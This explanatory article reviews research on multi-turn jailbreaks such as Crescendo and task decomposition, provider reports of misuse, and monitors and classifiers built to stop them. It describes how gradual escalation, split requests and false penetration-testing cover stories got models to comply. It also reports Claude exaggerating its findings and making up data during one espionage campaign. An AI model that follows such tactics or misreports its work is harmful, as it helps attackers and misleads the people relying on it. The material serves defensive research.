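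The researchers first tried the method by hand on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with up to four attempts per task. It worked in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task. The ten tasks ranged from a rant full of swearing to instructions for making an illegal drug, so a success didn't always mean serious harm. In two cases on Google's Gemini service, a filter caught the answer after the model had written it.

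### The foot in the door

Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a person who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser demonstrated the effect in 1966, in *Compliance Without Pressure*. They phoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later they asked the women to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list the household products. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who received only the larger request.

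The comparison with models is imperfect. The women's earlier agreement still had an effect three days later, and in a second experiment the effect appeared even when a different person made the larger request. A model, by contrast, has only its context window. Russinovich and Salem (2025) write in *Crescendo*, an article for a wider technical audience, that the automated version of the attack doesn't work on systems that keep no conversation history.

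The explanation may differ too. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small request start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. A language model's behaviour could have a more mechanical explanation, since the model produces text that fits the text before it.

### The swear-word experiment

Russinovich and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 70B. Its weights are public, so they could read the probability of each possible next word. They gave the model a friendly line of dialogue, then gradually surrounded it with angrier text. The probability that the next line would contain a particular swear word rose with each addition.

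They then tried to get a paragraph containing a swear word in three requests. The first was about swearing in general, the second was about the word itself, and the third asked for the paragraph, referring back to the word without naming it. Llama 2 usually began its refusals with "I" and its compliant answers with "Sure", so the researchers used the probabilities of those two words to estimate the chances of refusal and compliance.

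| Requests the model received | Chance of complying with the last one |
|---|---|
| Middle only | 36.2% |
| Opening, middle | 99.99% |
| Middle, closing | 17.3% |
| Opening, middle, closing | 99.9% |
| Opening, middle, closing with the word named outright | below 1% |

Like the 1966 experiment, the design compares responses to a request with and without a smaller request before it. Without the opening request, the model had a 36.2% chance of complying with the middle one and, if it did, a 17.3% chance of writing the paragraph, or about 6% overall. With the opening request, it was almost certain to write the paragraph.

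The last row doesn't fit the foot-in-the-door explanation well. The women in Palo Alto agreed to a large request that the caller stated openly, whereas Llama 2 refused an explicit request even though it had just complied with two related ones. If complying earlier had made the model more willing to help, it should have complied with the explicit request too. The model seems to have reacted partly to how objectionable the latest message looked by itself, and a message that only refers back to an earlier answer looks harmless.

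That can't be the whole explanation, because the same closing request succeeded only 17.3% of the time without the opening request. To measure how much the model's own text contributed, the researchers cut its last answer before the closing request down to one sentence, then restored the rest a sentence at a time. The chance of compliance rose as they added sentences, except where a sentence acknowledged that the word was controversial. One sentence had a larger effect than the others, but the chance still reached 100% without it, so no single sentence was responsible.

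This was one short conversation with a 2023 model about a harmless task. The measure also covers only the first word of each reply, and a reply that starts with "Sure" can still be useless. The conversation is good evidence that context can turn a refusal into compliance, but weak evidence about how often this happens with dangerous requests.

### What changes inside the model

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, one list at each layer of its processing. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read properties of the text from these numbers. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful answers from harmless ones in single exchanges. The probes were more than 99% accurate on text held out from training.

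The researchers then applied the probes to five successful Crescendo conversations with Llama 3 8B. They kept the final harmful answer the same and varied how much of the earlier conversation they included in the model's input. As they included more of it, the probes labelled a smaller share of the answer harmful. The largest drop usually came from adding just one earlier exchange. When they replaced the earlier conversation with a blunt request for the same thing, the share rose again in every case.

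Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no single message in the conversation contains enough harmful context to trigger a refusal. By the last message, the model has everything needed to produce the forbidden answer, but its internal state still resembles its state during harmless exchanges.

This would also explain why circuit breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, transferred so badly to multi-turn attacks. They are a form of extra training that disrupts a model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful content. In earlier tests, they lowered the average success rate of unfamiliar single-prompt attacks to 3.8%. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks on ten harmful goals, and 54.2% succeeded against Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the ordinary version. The developers had trained the circuit breakers on single exchanges, where the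 probes also worked.

The role of the model's own answers is less clear. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, the probe's labels hardly changed, so it apparently made little difference whether the text came from the model or the user. Hiding the model's earlier answers from its later processing increased the share labelled harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others. The model's answers may matter mainly because they add relevant text to the context window that the attacker might otherwise have to write. Ha, Kim and colleagues also found in *M2S* that multi-turn attacks written by people remained effective after conversion into a single prompt.

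The probe was trained on single exchanges, so a lower harmfulness score might reflect some other feature of a long conversation, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. They also looked closely at only five conversations, using two versions of one small model.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied three small models under three multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo. They compared the models' internal states during attacks with their states during harmless conversations on matching topics, rather than using a probe trained on single exchanges. The two became easier to tell apart as the conversations went on, and were easiest to separate when the model had the full history. Signs of harmfulness were only weakly related to the internal signals associated with refusal. They conclude that the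 attacks don't work by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the model's answer with a detector built from single exchanges. Husieva and Alvarez looked at the end of the user's message and got their best results from a detector built from whole conversations. Both findings can be true if a gradual attack leaves a recognisable trace that differs from the one single harmful requests leave. In that case, refusal training on single requests might miss the attack.

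Some of the growing difference could arise simply because the later messages in an attack are often more openly harmful, which Husieva and Alvarez offer as one explanation. Neither study tests causes, since neither changed the internal signal of harmfulness during a conversation to see whether the model would start refusing.

### How much repetition could explain

If each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

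1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A long conversation gives an attacker many chances, so a high success rate in a study of escalation could come from the gradual steps or simply from the number of tries. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 89% of the time.

*SEMA-Auto* (2026) notes that the standard score treats a whole conversation as one attempt and judges only the last answer, although an evaluator could also count every turn as an attempt. The turns are not independent, so the formula above doesn't apply to them. Single prompts are also hard to score, because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore sends the same plain request several times, instead of relying only on settings that always produce the same answer.

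The original Crescendo comparison illustrates the effect of repetition well. Russinovich and colleagues built a tool in which GPT-4 writes the attacker's messages, and ran it on 50 harmful tasks from AdvBench. Each task got ten attempts of up to ten rounds, and when the target refused, the tool could withdraw the message and try another. GPT-4 also judged the results, with a second check of its judgments and a manual review of the best results. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded and the percentage of tasks with at least one successful attempt.

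| Attack | GPT-4, attempts | GPT-4, tasks | Gemini Pro, attempts | Gemini Pro, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2 | 98 | 82.6 | 100 |
| PAIR | 40.0 | 76 | 33.0 | 80 |
| Many-shot jailbreak | 37.0 | 86 | 35.4 | 88 |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6 | 82 | 42.4 | 92 |

These models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. PAIR is the prompt-rewriting attack from the 2024 question-splitting experiment. The many-shot jailbreak fills one long prompt with examples of harmful compliance, and the Contextual Interaction Attack prepares a series of questions in advance.

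According to the paper's summary, Crescendo performed 29% to 61% better than other methods on GPT-4. Those figures appear to be the difference in success rates divided by Crescendo's own rate. The difference is usually divided by the other method's rate, which makes Crescendo's success rate 40% higher than PAIR's.

Repeated attempts helped PAIR less than the formula predicts. If every task had a 40% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts would have succeeded on more than 99% of tasks, but PAIR succeeded on 76%. The average hides large differences between tasks. Suppose each attempt succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. The average is 20%, but ten attempts would succeed on about 50% of the tasks, instead of the 89% expected if every task had a 20% chance.

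On GPT-4, PAIR failed all ten attempts on 12 of the 50 tasks. Crescendo succeeded at least once on at least 11 of those, which repetition alone is unlikely to explain. On the tasks where each attack succeeded at least once, about 57% of Crescendo's attempts and 53% of PAIR's succeeded, so Crescendo's advantage came mostly from succeeding on tasks where PAIR always failed. On Gemini Pro, Crescendo was also about twice as reliable as PAIR on the tasks where each succeeded at least once.

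The comparison isn't entirely fair to PAIR, because the attacker in a single Crescendo attempt could withdraw up to ten messages and try again after each one.

### Giving every attack the same budget

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench to test how much the success of five multi-turn attacks depends on extra tries. They first ran each attack with its original settings and up to 50 messages to the target model. They then allowed only ten messages in total, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh start after a failure.

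The smaller budget changed Crescendo's success rate by −3 to +5 points on the four target models. The success rates of two other attacks, Chain of Attack and ActorBreaker, fell by 12 to 36 points. Those two rely on backtracking or restarting after a failure, which means much of their original success came from searching. Crescendo seems to get most of its effect within a single short conversation.

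The same study also shows that an attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. Each attack had its own judge model, and some judges were much more lenient than others. Zhang and colleagues rescored the attacks, counting a success only if three different judges agreed. The table gives the results for GPT-5, in percent.

| Attack | Original budget and judge | Small budget, original judge | Small budget, three judges |
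|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 11.3 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 7.6 |
| XTeaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 18.3 |

On GPT-5, Crescendo looked like the weakest attack under the original conditions but was second best under equal ones. It was the best attack on the other three models, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3. Foot-In-The-Door fell from 65.4% to 7.6% entirely because of the change of judges. The results under the original conditions alone would therefore mislead a reader about both the attacks and GPT-5.

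Crescendo and XTeaming, which did best under equal conditions, write each message in response to the model's previous answer, while the other three attacks plan theirs in advance. This supports the idea that building on the model's answers matters, though the attacks also differ in other ways.

When Zhang and colleagues allowed Crescendo several complete runs, its success rate rose within the first few. Repeating the same general plan, with only random variation between runs, eventually worked about as well as using a set of deliberately different plans. An attacker apparently doesn't need to come up with many different plans.

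### What human testers did

The automated attacks are only a rough substitute for human attackers. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced testers attack four defences on 240 HarmBench tasks through an ordinary chat window. Up to three testers could try each task, and each tester had 30 minutes. At least one other person, and then GPT-4o, checked every apparent success.

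On the three defences that allowed a comparison, the testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated single-prompt attacks combined. On the fourth, a closed system called Cygnet, they succeeded on 70.4% of tasks, although its developers had reported that every earlier attack failed. A successful attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average.

Li and colleagues published 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 messages from the testers, an average of about five each. Of the successes on HarmBench, 91.62% took more than one message. This suggests that conversation is important, but not that escalation is, because the testers could send as many messages as they liked within the time limit. A conversation of five messages might consist of five small steps, or of four refused requests and a rephrasing that happened to work. Li and colleagues sorted the attacks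 into seven tactics, and only one, a series of harmless-looking turns that add up to a harmful request, closely matches escalation.

They also warn against comparing the human testers' success rates directly with those of automated attacks. The human attacks could use several turns, several testers and a choice of settings for the model's randomness, while the automated attacks had one turn and sometimes needed access to the model's internals. Human testing also costs far more, and a comparison at equal cost could give a different result.

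The testers found it harder to extract technical knowledge. Li and colleagues gave them 43 biology questions to put to a model that had gone through unlearning. Their success rate was lower than against any of the HarmBench defences, even without the 30-minute limit, but still 39.6 percentage points higher than that of the best automated attack. Most had no specialist background in biology and, like the novices in the laboratory trial, may not have known what to ask.

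### The opening message and the ones after it

Multi-turn attacks can get most of their successes from the first message, when there is no earlier conversation to escalate from. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to persuade other models over as many as five turns and recorded when each attack succeeded. Against four small models, the opening message alone succeeded on 63% to 71% of 543 harmful requests, and the total after five turns was 80% to 94%. The opening message therefore accounted for between about two-thirds and five-sixths of the successes.

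Feng and colleagues rewarded early success more than late success, so the attacking model learned to make its strongest attempt in the opening request. They expected target models to refuse most opening requests, which would keep the attack multi-turn, but this mostly didn't happen on the targets they tested. When they removed the preference for early success, the success rate on one target fell by less than three points and the successes came later, so the timing depends partly on what the designer rewards.

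PsychJail's label as a multi-turn attack can be misleading, because much of its performance on these models comes from a strong single prompt. All four targets were models of seven to nine billion parameters from 2024 or earlier, which are much easier to attack than current commercial models.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, tested how much the earlier messages contribute to multi-turn attacks. They took conversations in which the attack had succeeded, removed one earlier exchange at a time, and generated a new answer to the same final request. The new answer was safe for 47.1% of the removed exchanges, so the attack seemed to need them. The attack still succeeded without the other 52.9%, so those were redundant.

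Both figures are probably a little misleading. Answers can vary by chance, and an attack that works only half the time would often fail on a second run with nothing removed, so some of the 47.1% of exchanges that appeared necessary may not be. Two exchanges might also do the same job, so that removing either makes no difference but removing both would stop the attack. An attacker therefore couldn't necessarily drop all of the 52.9% of exchanges that appeared redundant.

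He and colleagues ran the same test on failed attacks, and in 5.9% of cases removing an exchange made the attack succeed. So the earlier conversation can sometimes protect the model, though this too could be partly chance.

These findings are compatible with the results of PsychJail. In the study by He and colleagues, each attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, so the only conversations with earlier exchanges to remove were those where the opening message had failed. Later messages can matter a great deal in those conversations, even if many attacks succeed without them.

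He and colleagues also compared attacks with one attempt per task, counting a conversation of several messages as one attempt. On HarmBench tasks, the best single-prompt attack succeeded more often than Crescendo on Qwen2.5-7B (71% to 64%) and Llama 3.1 8B (47% to 23%). Crescendo did better on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, succeeding 11% of the time compared with 3% to 4% for the single-prompt attacks. ActorAttack, another multi-turn method, reached 41% on that model.

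Multi-turn attacks therefore seem to gain the most over single-prompt attacks on models that already resist the latter. This is plausible because refusal training concentrates on single requests, which leaves models weaker against gradual ones. But the pattern isn't reliable, because in the 2025 biology test Crescendo did worse than the best single-prompt jailbreak on GPT-5, which also resists direct requests.

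*MultiBreak* (2026) also compares single prompts with conversations at one attempt each, and reports higher success for conversations with the same harmful goals. An automated tool wrote the single prompts, so the size of the gap depends on the tool's quality. Every comparison of escalation with repetition has a similar problem, because it tests particular versions of both, and a better single-prompt attack could close the gap without any change in the model.

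On balance, the evidence supports a real effect of context. The swear-word experiment changed the context but not the request, and Crescendo kept its success rate without most of its extra tries. But repeated attempts explain a large part of many published scores, especially for attacks that restart often, and lenient judges explain another part.

### Results on newer models

Crescendo succeeded much less often on GPT-5 than on its predecessor. With the small budget and three judges, Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 18.3% on GPT-5 and 67.3% on GPT-4o. Commercial models often run behind additional filters, so some of the improvement may come from these and not from the model.

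A low score for a method from 2024 doesn't show that a model would resist a newer one. Zhang and colleagues built a combined attack from parts of Crescendo and XTeaming and tried all three on 21 models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4. The combined attack did best on 19, and on several it beat Crescendo by more than 20 points.

In OpenAI's multi-turn test of GPT-6 Astra, a single lapse counts as a failure, so the result can depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model that gives way in 20% of independent attempts would pass a one-attempt test 80% of the time, but a ten-attempt test only 11% of the time.

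## Cases found on commercial AI services

Most evidence that people use these attacks outside laboratories comes from AI companies, which publish reports on customers they have banned. A company can see what a customer asked for, but it often has to guess why. Someone may split up a harmful task to stop a model from refusing it, or may just ask for one thing at a time, as people ordinarily do. Screening each request separately can miss both, but only someone trying to avoid refusals is likely to change tactics when a safeguard improves.

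### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its agent for programmers, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that they got into a handful of them.

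The group had built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The software tracked the whole attack and collected the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. People still chose the targets and made the final decisions about what to steal.

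Anthropic based its estimate on the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. The estimate describes how the group divided the labour, not misuse uplift, and Anthropic doesn't estimate what the group could have done without Claude. The group relied mostly on freely available security tools, which a well-resourced team could presumably have run itself, though more slowly. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, so people had to check its work.

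The group apparently split the work on purpose, but its operators also falsely told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting the model to take part. Companies do hire testers to attack their networks in many of the same ways as real intruders, so a false story can make a whole attack look acceptable, while splitting the work only disguises its parts.

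Once an attack was under way, the cover story may have mattered more than splitting up the tasks. Over several days, Claude kept records of the passwords and other credentials it had collected and the systems it had found. A model with those records would be unlikely to mistake the work for unrelated programming jobs, but it could still believe that the network's owner had agreed to the test. In that case, checking who the customer was would have helped more than showing the model more of the attack. Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude refused when the operators used only one of the two tactics, so outsiders can't separate their effects.

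Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

The 13-page report contains no logs or technical indicators (the internet addresses and other traces that security teams use to check their own networks for signs of an attacker). Outside researchers therefore can't use it to confirm that the group was Chinese, that Claude did most of the work, or that each job looked legitimate.

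### Questions asked one at a time

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. According to Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025), police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) reports that he also asked where to get supplies along his route and which phones he could activate without giving personal information.

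Brown and colleagues use the case to introduce decomposition attacks, because Livelsberger asked separate questions instead of asking how to build a bomb. The case arguably fits the formal definition by Pramod and colleagues, which requires harmful intent but not a wish to avoid refusal. But the published questions are plain requests for facts, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that he was trying to trick the model. He may have used ChatGPT like a search engine.

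Livelsberger asked a long list of questions over one hour, according to Tom's Hardware. If he asked them in one conversation, a monitor covering all of it would have received the questions about explosives, guns and anonymous phones together. Some of the questions were also suspicious individually. Police slides described in a news report kept by the AI Incident Database include questions about how to detonate explosives. A stricter filter might have blocked those without any other information about him, but it would also have blocked people with lawful reasons to ask.

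Police and OpenAI disagreed about how much the answers mattered. An assistant sheriff said ChatGPT had been instrumental to the plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel*. OpenAI's spokesperson said the model had given information already available online, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. Both statements could be true, since Livelsberger might have found the same facts elsewhere with more effort. The public may never learn much more about his planning. The Department of Defense classified his manifesto eight days after the explosion, which ended the local police investigation, according to The Black Vault's *Las Vegas police release full report on Cybertruck explosion*.

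The second case that Brown and colleagues describe as decomposition is a fraud involving remote jobs. OpenAI reported in *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (June 2025) that it had banned accounts linked to several suspected campaigns. The behaviour resembled schemes that others have connected to North Korea, but OpenAI couldn't determine where the users were.

OpenAI saw two types of user. The core operators tried to automate writing résumés for invented applicants and looked for people in the United States who would receive company laptops on their behalf. Other users, possibly contractors, used ChatGPT to help with application forms, coding tests and interview questions.

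Brown and colleagues say the operators broke the fraud into harmless-looking requests instead of asking for help with it directly. OpenAI's account doesn't make this claim or mention any attempt to avoid refusals. Applying for a job already involves separate steps, and an honest applicant might ask for help with each. Some of the requests also didn't look harmless, such as those about making a company laptop appear to be in the right country.

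The division of labour could have hidden the fraud even if nobody intended to deceive the model. A contractor's account might contain little more than an ordinary applicant's questions, while the evidence of invented applicants was in someone else's account. OpenAI says it can't independently assess whether the campaigns succeeded, but that using AI at every step exposed the operators because its investigators could follow the whole process. Splitting a task conceals less if one company receives all the parts and looks at them together. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI says it focuses on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions".

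### Deliberate and accidental splitting in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it has clearer examples of deliberate task splitting. One Iranian user developed malware and fake login pages through free accounts spread over 16 single-user organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious direct requests. The user also divided projects into harmless-looking web-development requests, and Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the work was spread over later, smaller sessions.

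This is the closest match in the published cases to the drop in refusals that splitting tasks caused in DecompBench. The comparison is limited because Anthropic doesn't report a refusal rate for the fragmented requests or say how many direct requests it counted.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group hid what the software was for and split the work so that no single session revealed the group's full intent. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to help work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that didn't need Claude.

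Other attackers divided work mainly to get more done. A Chinese-speaking espionage group ran "agent swarms", in which one agent split reconnaissance and other tasks among many agents working in parallel. Honest programmers organise agents this way too, so dividing a task is weak evidence that someone is trying to avoid refusals. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign may also have split its work partly for speed.

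A Russia-based procurement manager used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for government and defence customers. Anthropic says such activity is hard to identify because each price enquiry, tender document and supplier search looks ordinary. Buying goods normally involves these separate documents, so there is no reason to think the manager split the task to get past a safeguard. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described how to get around European trade controls, and a filter for sanctions evasion could have caught those individually.

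In another case, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. Anthropic says the deception wasn't visible within any exchange, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. The instructions did tell the personas never to disclose that they were automated, which was a clue, but a monitor would have needed to know how the apps were advertised to be sure that the studio was deceiving its customers.

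Anthropic also found a real case of the model combinations that Jones and colleagues tested. In May 2026 its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered a virus in ways that affected its spread and immune escape. The request led investigators to a platform used by dozens of life scientists. Its developers had built a way to redirect requests that Claude would refuse, sending them to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. It banned the accounts it found, but the operator regained access within days.

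Clear examples of escalation attacks are harder to find in these reports. The closest are users who kept going after a refusal. One China-based user asked for a report on suppressing dissent, and Claude refused. After further prompting, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. Another user, who was building a platform to manipulate elections in Malaysia, responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording. Anthropic doesn't publish the conversations, so it is unclear whether these users escalated gradually or rephrased the request until it worked.

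### How far provider reports can be trusted

Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel ones it found and "aren't typical misuse", so they can't show how common either attack is or what share of attempts a provider catches. Providers are also more likely to notice large or careless operations than someone who asks a few well-chosen questions.

The Las Vegas case is a useful check on this bias because it came to light through the harm it caused. According to The Star, an OpenAI investigator looked for Livelsberger's chats only after police had identified him. One case can't give a detection rate, but it shows that a provider can hold the relevant questions for days without connecting them to a planned attack. Anthropic also learned of two of the influence operations in its 2026 report through outside tips, one of them from OpenAI.

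Each company sees mainly what happens on its own service. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier called such reports a "brief window" and predicted that attackers would run models on their own computers by the following year. This has only partly happened. Many of the attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report still used hosted models, but a surveillance platform built for Mali's state intelligence service ran on local models. The platform kept working after Anthropic banned the developer who had used Claude to build it.

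The companies also have an interest in how they present these cases, because a report of a sophisticated attack can make a model look powerful and its maker look vigilant. Anthropic ends its 2025 report by arguing that the abilities used in the attack also make Claude crucial for defence. The reports do include unflattering details, such as Claude inventing results and a surveillance operation in which it complied across many sessions without intervention. Those details make the accounts more believable, but they come from the same company and are just as hard to check.

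Anthropic's 2026 report gives technical indicators for many cases, which the 2025 report did not. Indicators such as domain names help other companies recognise an attacker, but they don't show what the attacker asked the model. To test whether each request looked harmless, researchers would need the requests, or at least a representative sample, with refusal rates for the direct and split versions of each task. In the Las Vegas case, police published some of the questions, so outsiders can judge how suspicious those looked.

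## Defences that judge the whole conversation

When an attacker keeps all the steps of an attack in one conversation, a safeguard that takes in the whole conversation has the evidence it needs. A developer can train the model itself on such conversations or run a separate system that judges them. Neither approach helps much when an attacker spreads the steps over several conversations.

### Training the model on conversations

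Refusal training focuses on single requests, so an obvious remedy for escalation is to train the model on whole conversations that lead toward harm, to teach it where to stop.

In preference training, the developer takes a conversation, produces two possible next replies, marks one as better and trains the model to make that one more likely. In a conversation that is heading toward harm, the better reply is a refusal or a safe partial answer. In a harmless conversation on a similar subject, it is a helpful answer. The harmless conversations matter as much as the harmful ones, because a model trained only on harmful conversations can lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

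Reinforcement learning lets the model play out conversations and rewards it for how they go. A single reward for a whole conversation is crude, because if a model gives four sensible replies and then a harmful one, all five receive the same penalty and the training also discourages the sensible ones. He and colleagues measured how much individual messages contribute to an attack and used those measurements to score each turn separately. They built the method to train an attacking model, then reused the scores to train models to resist attacks. The defensive version covers conversations where the risk is still latent as well as those where the harm is direct. They report that it allowed earlier intervention and improved the balance between safety and usefulness.

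Those scores are subject to the same chance variation as the measurements behind them. A model trained to resist one kind of attack may also fail against another, as the poor results of circuit breakers against Crescendo suggest.

Published figures give a rough idea of how often defences refuse harmless requests. In their paper on the SpecGuard monitor, Li and colleagues collected results for three defences that change a model's weights: circuit breakers, X-Boundary and TARS. On two sets of multi-turn conversations, the defences had a recall of 80% to 83% and a false-positive rate of 4% to 9%. TARS had the lowest false-positive rate on both sets and about the same recall as the others, so refusing more harmless requests doesn't necessarily stop more attacks. The figures come from separate papers with different test procedures, and circuit breakers did worse in the Crescendo test by Bullwinkel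 and colleagues.

### Safety notes for agents

*Unsafer in Many Turns* proposed ToolShield, a defence for agents that requires no training. Before anyone uses a new tool, the system explores what the tool can do and condenses the lessons into short safety notes, which stay in the agent's context window as fixed guidelines.

*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports an independent test of ToolShield on MT-AgentRisk, the set of spread-out agent tasks. ToolShield lowered the average attack success rate across six models from 84% to 55%. The paper's own defence, DART, lowered it to 25% and beat ToolShield on all six models. If the two defences were equally good, DART would have a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six comparisons.

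DART scored 85% on utility, a measure of how well the agent still does its ordinary work, while ToolShield scored 91%. The paper attributes the difference to ToolShield's notes, which stay the same however a run develops, while DART's intervention depends on the run so far. An operator who switched from ToolShield to DART would prevent 30 more attacks in every 100 and lose six points of utility. That seems a good trade where agents can do serious damage, though the researchers were testing their own method against a competitor's.

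ToolShield was the most durable of the instruction-only defences tested in *STAC* (2025), but 78.1% of attacks still succeeded once the attacker adapted.

Fixed notes can warn an agent about what a tool makes possible, but they don't track what a particular user has already done with it. Checking each action against fixed rules has the same weakness. AgentSpec, a system of hand-written rules for individual tool calls, did not flag decomposition attacks because every call satisfied its rule. Some newer defences do track a user's earlier actions. MAGE, described in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), keeps a separate memory of safety-relevant facts and consults it before each action.

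### Judging an answer with its question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's exchange classifier, which reads a prompt and its answer together. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, each time in the context of the conversation.

Anthropic tested the classifier by asking people to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 to the exchange classifier, so the rate per query roughly halved.

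Fifteen vulnerabilities are too few for a firm comparison. If the two systems had been equally weak, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the fifteen about a quarter of the time. But the time testers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. They took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four attacks that got answers to all eight questions from the older system, and 100 hours to find the only such attack on the exchange classifier.

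The exchange classifier requires extra computing, so Anthropic first put a smaller classifier in front of it. The small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% to a larger one, which makes the final decision. The small classifier can therefore be set to flag requests readily, because its mistakes on harmless ones use some extra computing but don't annoy users. Together with other improvements, this reduced the system's computing use by a factor of 5.4 at a similar vulnerability rate.

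In the final version, a probe on the guarded model's internal activations does the first check instead. Training smooths the probe's scores over a run of neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set it off. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the original exchange classifier. It flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first Constitutional Classifiers. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no one found an attack that got answers to all eight questions in the detail an unguarded model would give.

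Judging the whole conversation suits escalation attacks, which end in a forbidden answer, but does much less against decomposition, because the subtasks and their answers are acceptable even when read together.

### Rereading the conversation at every step

To catch a decomposition attack within one conversation, a monitor has to judge the user's requests together. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that rereads all of the user's requests each time a new one arrives. It estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal and stops the conversation when the estimate passes a threshold.

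The researchers also built a test set, DecomposedHarm, with 4,634 tasks. They include agent jobs, image requests and questions, and each has a version split into harmless-looking parts. The split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o. A small model with a carefully written prompt stopped 93% of the attacks. It did better than Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, and cut costs by 90% and delays by half.

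The monitor also held up when Chen and colleagues mixed many unrelated tasks into the attacks and used automated testing to look for weaknesses. Similarly, when Pramod and colleagues inserted harmless requests between the harmful steps of agent tasks from DecomposedHarm, recall fell by only one to five percentage points.

Pramod and colleagues also confirmed that the earlier messages help. On all nine models where they compared the two, a monitor given the full conversation had an AUC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than one given only the latest message. The gain is modest because the latest-message monitor already reached about 0.9 on most models. That monitor read the agent's messages, which can reveal more than the user's requests.

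Rereading the whole conversation after every message takes more computation as the conversation grows. Over 30 messages, a monitor that does this processes 1 + 2 + … + 30 messages, or 465 in total, while one that reads each message once processes 30. Small monitor models make rereading practical. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, even a model with two billion parameters kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on split tasks.

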